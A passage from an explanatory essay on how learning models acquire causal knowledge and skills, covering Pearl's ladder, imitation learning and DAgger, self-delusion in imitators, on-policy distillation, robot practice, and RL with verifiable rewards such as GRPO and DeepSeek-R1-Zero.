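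The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Asking what a symptom tells us about a disease is seeing, and asking whether aspirin would cure my headache is doing (*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, 2026). Imagining covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the lower levels generally do not determine the higher ones. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences among the probabilities. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems with *n* variables in which the information still missing after infinitely many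 observations grows as *n*².

Observation is enough when the learner can add the right assumptions. If it already knows which variables influence which, algorithms by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl determine whether a given effect can be calculated from the records. If it doesn't, the records alone can only narrow the possibilities to a set of causal graphs that fit equally well. Knowing the order of events helps, since recovery can't have caused an earlier treatment. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from ordered sequences that meet standard causal assumptions. But those assumptions normally exclude hidden common causes, and the order of treatment and recovery doesn't show whether a doctor chose the treatment because of how ill the patient looked.

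### The case for acting

Acting helps because the learner then controls, or at least knows, what determines the action. If a doctor decides whom to treat by tossing a coin, the severity of the illness no longer affects who gets treated. If the doctor treats the sickest patients first, severity still has an effect, but the doctor knows how ill each patient looked and can correct for it. Someone who later reads records that omit severity can do neither.

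Pearl argued from this in 2018 that a machine learning system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute his argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

Levine (2021) argues in *Understanding the World Through Action* that an agent that learns to control its environment in many different ways will necessarily develop a causal understanding of it, because to bring about any outcome on demand, the agent has to know how its actions affect the environment over long periods. Levine imagines a robot that does jobs for its user and, in its spare time, thinks of other outcomes it might produce and practises producing them.

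Levine mostly proposes offline RL, which learns from recorded experience, followed by some practice, because he thinks live collection makes it hard to get enough varied data. His argument therefore supports training a system to bring about outcomes more than it supports having the system gather its own data. But the right objective can't supply information that the data lack. If the hospital records had no severity column, offline RL with a reward for each recovery would learn to withhold the drug. Levine acknowledges the general difficulty that offline RL has to work out what would have happened after an action nobody took.

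### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl's conclusion applies to learners whose data contain no interventions, but language models train on text that describes many. A report of a randomised trial gives the 65% and 55% directly, and a programmer who writes that the crash stopped after she deleted line 40 also describes an intervention. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Text also contains causal conclusions that people have already drawn. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes GPT-4's above-chance answers about which of two things causes the other to regularities in the writing of people who understood the causes.

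A general system will face causal questions that nobody has tested, so it needs to know how to experiment as well as how to use second-hand results. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner can learn to experiment passively.

Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. For five steps, the agent can set a variable to a value and see what happens to the others. It then gets a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and earns a reward based on the result. The researchers wrote an expert program that sets each variable in turn, infers the graph from the results and computes the best action. The agent, a transformer, learned only by imitating records of this expert and took no actions of its own in training.

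The training records excluded every graph in which D influences E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E, and it earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's method better than they matched four simpler rules, two of them based on correlations, so it had apparently learned to use the results of its experiments. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent experimented on exactly those five, including in combinations absent from the training records.

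They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. It had to change objects and pick them up to find out which property (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The prompt held four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could then discover that the third property earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

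So a learner can acquire a strategy for experimenting without interacting during training. It still has to interact when it uses that strategy, and follow-up tests confirmed that watching was not enough then. Its training also depended on someone else's interaction, because the records it learned from showed an expert experimenting. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and their causal graphs were small and had no loops.

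Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, also tested Pearl's claim, asking whether a model trained only to predict text could reach his level of imagining. They invented a small language to describe 59,049 causal systems, each with four variables. Some strings reported what happened after an intervention, and others stated what would have happened under a different one. For 1,000 of the systems, the transformer saw only the reports, yet it answered what-if questions about them with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The researchers could also read many of the causal links from the network's internal activity. In the example they show, altering one link there changed the answers as the mathematics predicts.

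Other evidence is less favourable. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows that ordinary next-word training does not teach transformers to rely only on the causally relevant parts of a text, and that more data and larger models don't fix the resulting failures on unfamiliar input. Its remedy is a different training algorithm for prediction, which doesn't require the model to act.

Current language models are also poor experimenters. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a limited budget to find out which variables directly affect an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Bad experimental design, rather than bad inference, accounted for 94.5% of the errors that the team could attribute. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received results from properly controlled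 experiments, and in 9 of 15 when the other variables had been allowed to vary. A budget 125 times larger raised success from 17% to 78%, mostly because the models tried more candidates. Even then, only 15% of the attempts included a controlled experiment.

On a similar test in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.6% for random graphs and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. The researchers treat these results more as a check on the benchmark than as a judgment of the models.

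Neither benchmark isolates passive learning, because developers also train such assistants with RL. But three models in Liu and colleagues' study that never ran controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a five-step written procedure. They could evidently carry out the method, though they still scored below stronger models.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A passive learner that starts to act can also go wrong, regardless of its experimental skill, by treating its own choices as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box itself,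 at random, it will still predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The effect is worse over several steps. Take a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model doesn't know the best arm, so each starts at 20%. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats that pull as though the expert had made it, it multiplies the probability of the pull by the probability of the loss:

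$$P(\text{arm 3 is best} \mid \text{pull, loss}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

After a failure, the model's probability for arm 3 has risen from 20% to 33%. The model's own choice revealed nothing about the machine, so only the loss should count:

$$P(\text{arm 3 is best} \mid do(\text{pull}), \text{loss}) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

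When the model treats its own choices as evidence, each further losing pull of arm 3 doubles its odds on that arm relative to any other, when it should cut them to a third. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model that made this mistake got stuck on a wrong arm twice. With the correct calculation, it settled on the best arm in all three.

A language model can do the same with words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the model's input, and in human writing a confidently stated name is good evidence that the writer knew it. The model may therefore treat its guess as a fact.

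More demonstrations don't fix this, because the model's predictions about the expert are already right. Imitators also drift gradually away from the demonstrated situations in long tasks, but that is a separate problem. The error is negligible when the model can see or easily infer what the expert saw. The agent in Lampinen and colleagues' five-variable task avoided the error because the expert it copied did not know the causal graph either and had to experiment to find it. Copying people who look things up, or who know the answer before they start, is riskier.

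Ortega and colleagues recommend counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact names the action the expert would have taken in its place. Training then makes that action more probable. As with the chess learner and the watching master, this requires interaction but no reward. They also argue that recordings can't, in general, replace the live expert. Once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording doesn't show what would have followed, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a different hidden situation. A learner with only recordings would need assumptions about what the expert knew.

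Douglas and colleagues show that the expert isn't needed if the model can train on the outcomes of its own actions. They trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the other five, which only the experts knew, changed from game to game. The model learned to expect the lock to open after it set the last switches, whatever settings it chose. The team then let it play, marked its failed games as failures and trained it on the results. By their measure, the gap between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.386 to 0.177. Its success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, but a model trained from scratch on random play succeeded only 0.05% of the time, so nearly all of the skill came from the recorded experts.

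A model can make a related error about its own future moves. In a three-round card game from the same paper, a player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they play next. A player who opens with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds in all three rounds. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its users ask it to play as winners do. Only a quarter of the random players who open with a diamond go on to win, so only a third of winners opened that way. The model therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time, as though it might blunder later, although it would in fact complete the winning sequence every time. Retraining it repeatedly on its own winning games raises that share to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, and eventually to certainty. Because the result decides which games the model copies, this remedy counts as RL in the borderline sense.

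### What a capable agent must know

Two theorems from Google DeepMind, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), make Levine's intuition about control precise. They concern an agent that makes a decision in an environment that somebody may have altered by forcing a variable to some value, shifting it, or applying a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows what has changed. If it makes nearly optimal decisions after every such change, its decisions alone determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model's errors shrink to zero as the decisions approach optimal. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

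Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The theorem covers decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, such as diagnoses, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other decisions.

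*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings, and varies the goals instead of the environment. A world model here means a prediction of what each action will lead to in each situation. The proof recovers such a model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door with probability 0.7. Before pressing it 100 times, the robot must commit to one of two goals: the door opens more than *k* times, or it opens *k* times or fewer. A competent robot will choose "more" when *k* is 50 and "fewer" when *k* is 90, and will switch at about 70. Anyone who watches where it switches learns the door's probability without touching the button.

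For an agent that can pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, the error in a probability *P* recovered in this way is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *δ* is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance. With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for 501. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible must encode an accurate model if it does so on long enough sequences. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model.

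The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal representation, because an agent can interact directly with the world, which is its own best model. Richens and colleagues rule this out for agents that can reach many long-range goals, at least when the agent can observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of that state. The theorem shows that information about the environment is present in the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

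Neither theorem restricts how the agent acquires its model. Richens and Everitt state that theirs holds regardless of training or architecture. Richens and colleagues trained their test agents on recorded sequences of random actions, and the models recovered from these agents grew more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. Like the hospital's coin flips, random actions can't have been influenced by anything hidden, so a learner can get good causal information from a log of them without having chosen any of the actions.

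According to the theorems, an agent that adapts to enough changes must encode a causal model, and Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. By Bareinboim's theorem, purely observational data almost always leave it undetermined. The data must therefore include interventions, unless the learner starts with assumptions strong enough to replace them. This is a good argument that, without such assumptions, somebody must intervene, but it doesn't show that the learner must. Richens and colleagues conclude that where a domain is too complex or unpredictable to model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning in that domain, no faster than the environment responds.

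## Why does imitation fail over long tasks, and what does practice add?

A model trained to imitate an expert can learn everything the expert knew and still fail at a long task. Its small mistakes take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it is likely to make more. A driving program that copies a careful driver is trained on thousands of images from the middle of the lane and none from the edge of the road, so it never learns to steer back.

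### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task lasts *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. In the situations that the expert gets into, the imitator chooses a different action with probability *ε*. Until its first departure from the expert, it meets only situations that the expert could have met, so the chance that the first departure comes at any particular step is at most *ε*. After that, the training data guarantee nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first departure at step *t* then adds at most *T* − *t* + 1 to the cost, and the total over all steps is

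$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

The looser bound, *εT²*, also holds for imitators that make most of their errors early. Doubling the length of a task can increase the total error about fourfold.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The program first trains on the expert's driving. It then drives by itself while the expert states, for each image, how they would have steered. The program adds those answers to its data, retrains on everything and drives again. Its data now include the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If it disagrees with the expert with probability *ε* in those situations, the extra cost is at most *uεT*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action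 can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. (The guarantee for the full algorithm adds a constant.)

With *ε* = 0.001, the bounds are:

| Steps (*T*) | Highest possible cost | Imitation, *εT*² | Learner acts, *u* = 1 | Learner acts, *u* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

At 1,000 steps, the imitation bound equals the cost of failing at every step, so it rules nothing out. For longer tasks, it exceeds any possible cost. The actual cost can be lower than the bound and still be high. For example, if each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of a slip and slips are never corrected, the expected cost is about 5 over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000.

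DAgger's advantage depends on mistakes being reversible. *u* is small if the expert could steer back onto the road within a second, but if one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the two bounds the same. The table also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because DAgger's *ε* covers the learner's own situations, which may be more varied and harder to learn than the expert's. DAgger also needs an expert to be available throughout, for a number of rounds that grows nearly in proportion to *T*.

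Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. An imitator trained only on a person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away and so never demonstrated what to do right next to one. With DAgger, the imitator got stuck during training and was shown the correct action, so it learned to get free.

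DAgger uses no reward. The expert names the right action, as the watching master did for the chess learner. The compounding-error argument therefore supports interaction, but not the claim that a learner needs RL.

### A case for plain imitation

The *εT*² bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't account for how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied how many are needed and found that plain imitation can do much better than the bound suggests.

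They assume that the network is able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Training must also minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the expert's action and is the same loss that language models use in pretraining. Their most favourable results further require the network to use the same weights at every step, as nearly all current systems do. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

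$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the highest total reward, |Π| is the number of different policies under consideration and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, a task of 1,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than one of 100. If every step can earn 1, then *R* = *T* and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

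The proof counts the episodes that contain any mistake. An imitator that departs from the expert in one episode out of 1,000 loses at most a thousandth of the possible reward, whatever happens after the departure. If each episode has 1,000 steps and slips are spread evenly over them, keeping to one bad episode in 1,000 requires an error rate of about one in a million per step. That rate is more attainable than it sounds, because a longer demonstration also contains more evidence against a policy that slips occasionally.

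Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, no interactive method can do better on every problem. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the episode, but it did when the task was to close a string of open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated expert.

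Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and they constructed cases where it does. In one, the expert's opening move is very hard to predict, but any opening is easy to follow up. A learner that acts can play a poor opening and learn the follow-up, while an offline imitator has to learn the opening. In another, the learner could tell at once which of two experts it is copying if it reached a particular situation, but neither expert ever goes there. They call these examples somewhat contrived.

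A more common problem is that the network can't represent the expert. A small model may be copying a much larger one, or a robot may have one camera while the person controlling it could see the whole room. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove this kind of error. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner sees less than its expert, the error of plain imitation depended strongly on task length, and DAgger's less so. The paper suggests that the underlying cause is this mismatch more than a shortage of data.

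Imitation can fail even more severely in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are quantities such as forces, the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long.

Experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reply that Block co-wrote, considers a learner that is meant to do as well as its expert would without the mistakes. If the expert errs at random with probability *η* per step, an imitator with only recordings of a task of *T* steps may need about (1 − *η*)<sup>−(*T*+2)</sup> times as many recordings as it would from an error-free expert. With *η* = 0.01, that factor is 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000. A learner that acts and asks the same unreliable expert for advice avoids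 this exponential growth. If the expert would always give the same answer in a given situation when not making an error, and the errors are scattered and not too frequent, the number of rounds of acting and asking needn't grow with the length of the task.

They tested this on small transformers that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each intermediate result. With a reliable expert, the transformers learned fastest by plain imitation, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. Their interactive method reached perfect accuracy even when the expert had a 20% chance of making an error at each symbol. With the same expert, the transformers learned nothing from plain imitation, and nothing from two standard interactive methods after more than a million queries.

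### Learning from another learner's experience

A learner can still need interaction even when its recordings include rewards. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two copies of a standard Atari-playing agent. Each was a network that estimates how many points every possible action will eventually bring and plays the action with the highest estimate. The active agent chose all the moves in training, and the passive agent learned from the same batches of experience, including rewards, in the same order. The passive agent generally ended up far worse, and across 57 games the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

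The researchers tested three explanations. One is that early errors could compound, because the networks learn partly from their own estimates of what comes next. To test this, they gave the passive network the active one's learning targets. The gap between the two networks narrowed only slightly, so compounding errors worsen the problem but don't cause it.

The data mattered more, because they consist mostly of moves that the active agent preferred and contain little information about the others. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did better relative to it.

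The last explanation is that a network has to estimate the value of actions it has rarely seen, and some estimates will be too high. If the active agent overrates a bad move, it plays the move, loses points and corrects the estimate. The passive agent can overrate the same move indefinitely, because it never plays the move in training. The gap between the two agents was smaller with wider networks, which are less likely to treat different situations alike. It closed when the agents shared every layer except the last.

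In a stricter version, the researchers copied an agent partway through its training. The original stopped learning but went on playing, and the copy trained on those games. The copy started with the same weights as the original, yet its play collapsed in all but the easiest games. Its play collapsed even when the copy only had to predict the final returns, an ordinary supervised task.

When 10–20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap shrank substantially, and an even mixture eliminated it. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that learning to act generally requires some interaction, unless the training method has strong safeguards. Both agents had the same rewards, so this result, like DAgger's, is evidence for interaction and not for reward. It also doesn't rule out passive learning. When the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates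 for all actions, including those the active agent didn't take, most of the gap disappeared, and in some games all of it did.

The safeguards are the main subject of research on offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed log. Some methods keep the policy close to actions that are common in the log. Others deliberately underestimate the value of rare actions, or use a learned model to fill in what the log leaves out. Large, varied logs also help. Earlier work had successfully trained Atari agents on complete logs of 200 million steps, whereas the tandem agents learned from the most recent million. But when Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent a longer memory, this mostly delayed its decline. An agent that never acts can learn from reward if the log is broad or the method limits reliance on estimates that the log doesn't support.

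### Language models that learn from their own drafts

A language model also imitates over a long task, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's answers, so it never sees its own mistakes partway through an answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each word. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration and compares the method to a coach grading every chess move on a scale from "blunder" to "brilliant".

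For each token *x* (a word or fragment of a word) that the student writes after the text *s*, the score is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x \mid s).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9 instead, the score is +0.6. Developers can use these scores as rewards in ordinary RL software. But the scores measure only agreement with the teacher, and nobody has to check whether the answer is right.

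*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares the method with RL on one model of 8 billion weights, tested on a 2024 mathematics competition called AIME:

| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only (the starting point) | 55.0% | not given |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The student did better in a tenth of the hours because it got feedback on every token, whereas RL gave it one score per answer. The 1,800 hours exclude the teacher's own training, which used RL, so RL was still necessary.

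Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result, raising a model from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 training steps. It estimated that continuing with teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lab extrapolated that estimate from a trend, since it didn't run the larger training.

Newer results suggest that one early sample of a student's own situations is usually enough, although the savings above suggest that it should keep practising as it improves. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote its answers only once, before training began, and reused them throughout. This worked better than continual practice for 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher, and was up to 11.4 times faster. In one pair, a student that began at 18.3% on four sets of competition problems reached 44.9% with continual practice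 and 57.4% with the fixed answers. The student's own situations still mattered, since answers written by the teacher did worse than the student's fixed ones in both pairs where the team tried them.

The apparent reason is that compounding error can also affect the teacher. A student that differs a lot from its teacher can write long, rambling answers that the teacher would never have produced, and the teacher's guidance on these is poor. When student and teacher were already similar, continual practice worked about as well as the fixed answers or slightly better.

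A teacher may also continue a mistake instead of correcting it. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher marks down the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from those phrases. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) finds that when the student's text already contains an error, this training can make the student more like the teacher without making it more accurate. Ross and Bagnell's analysis assumes that the expert acts correctly in any situation, but a language model often doesn't.

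### Robots and computers

The largest gains from practice are in robotics, where mistakes have physical consequences and demonstrations are expensive. Current robot models learn movements from recordings of people steering the robot by remote control. Imitation gives the models, at best, the skill and speed of those people.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence added practice to a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, a person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how far each moment is from success. The developers use its predictions to mark every recorded action as better or worse than expected, then retrain the robot's policy on all the data with the marks as an extra input. They can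 then set that input to "better" to request better actions.

On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Because the method combines rewards with DAgger-style corrections, we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Other systems rely on reward alone after the demonstrations. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot's average success rate over four real tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after RL, which used feedback from a world model. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that a method called DSRL raised the success rate of an earlier Physical Intelligence model from about 20% to nearly 100%. DSRL needed only 10,000 samples of practice because it learned which random starting values to feed the model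 instead of changing the model's weights.

Practice can make a robot's movements more direct even when it doesn't raise the success rate. In a small drawer-closing test in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a model trained only by imitation and one that had also practised in simulation each succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The practised model pushed the drawer straight shut, while the imitation-only model sometimes barely moved and had copied habits from its demonstrators, such as rotating the arm before pushing. A teacher who labels the robot's own attempts could have taught the imitation-only model to recover from errors, but would also have taught it the same unnecessary rotation. To unlearn that habit, a model needs a training signal based on results, such as success or time taken.

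Agents that operate computers can practise more easily, since their developers can reset a virtual machine and run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI trained Operator, the web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, first with supervised learning to read screens and click accurately, then with RL to reason, correct its errors and cope with unexpected events.

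## What does reinforcement learning add to a model that has learned from text?

Operator learned first from examples and then from rewards, which is now the usual order for language models. Training on rewards raises their scores a lot, but researchers disagree about why. RL might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might make the model reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally. If the latter is right, the abilities come from pretraining, and RL is only one possible way to make them reliable.

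### One training step

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards can train a model on mathematics questions with known answers. The model writes several answers to each question, picking each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. A program gives 1 to every answer with the right final result and 0 to the others. A training step then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model on other questions.

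The underlying rule is the one from the chess example, applied to text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The aim is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. The direction in which the weights should move is its gradient, known as the policy gradient:

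$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

There are too many possible answers to list, but the formula weights each one by the probability that the model writes it, so a few answers sampled from the model give a usable estimate.

Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change this direction on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the extra terms cancel. But it makes the estimate less noisy. It also lets wrong answers affect the update, since an answer with a reward of 0 would otherwise contribute nothing.

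An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict what number to subtract. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, simply uses the group's average. For answer $i$ in a group, the score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer scores 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

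To follow the update through to the weights, imagine a model with a single weight $\theta$ that decides between two methods. Setting up an equation always gives the right answer, and guessing never does. The model chooses the equation with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which starts at 25%. In this group, it used the equation once and guessed three times. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.75$ for the equation and $-p = -0.25$ for a guess, so the average over the group is

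$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\,1.73 \times 0.75 + 3 \times (-0.58) \times (-0.25)\,\right] = 0.433.$$

Adding 0.433 to $\theta$ raises the probability of the equation from 25% to 34%. The wrong answers contributed to this increase, because making a guess less likely makes the equation more likely. Real training adjusts billions of weights in much smaller steps. It also limits how much each answer's probability can change in one round, and often adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

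If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how useful the scores are depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards. A rare success has a large effect, since a single right answer among 16 scores 3.9, while right answers score 1 each if there are eight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

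### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* showed how much this procedure could do without any supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a base model with 671 billion weights on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

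Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%.) The model scored 86.7% when it wrote several answers and submitted the most common one. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both scores and answer lengths jumped, so part of the gain came from having room to reason for longer.

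R1-Zero did worse on tasks that its reward didn't cover. It mixed English and Chinese within one answer and scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with further stages of supervised fine-tuning and RL, scored 83.3%.

The experiment showed that a model doesn't need human demonstrations of reasoning between pretraining and RL, but not that the reasoning originated in RL. DeepSeek points out that the pretraining data held a large amount of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on many worked solutions. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidates, from which RL could select the good ones.

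### Does the base model already have the answers?

If RL only picks out answers the base model can already write, the base model should also find them given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After RL, it solves one of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would still solve only one.

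Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RL, using six sets of mathematics problems. The RL-trained versions solved more problems at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them on every set as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128. The results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

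During one model's RL training, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model couldn't. Base models also assigned high probability to answers that the RL-trained models had written, so they could already produce solutions of this kind. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. RL usually makes a model's answers less varied, but making the RL-trained model choose its words more randomly did not close the gap with the base model.

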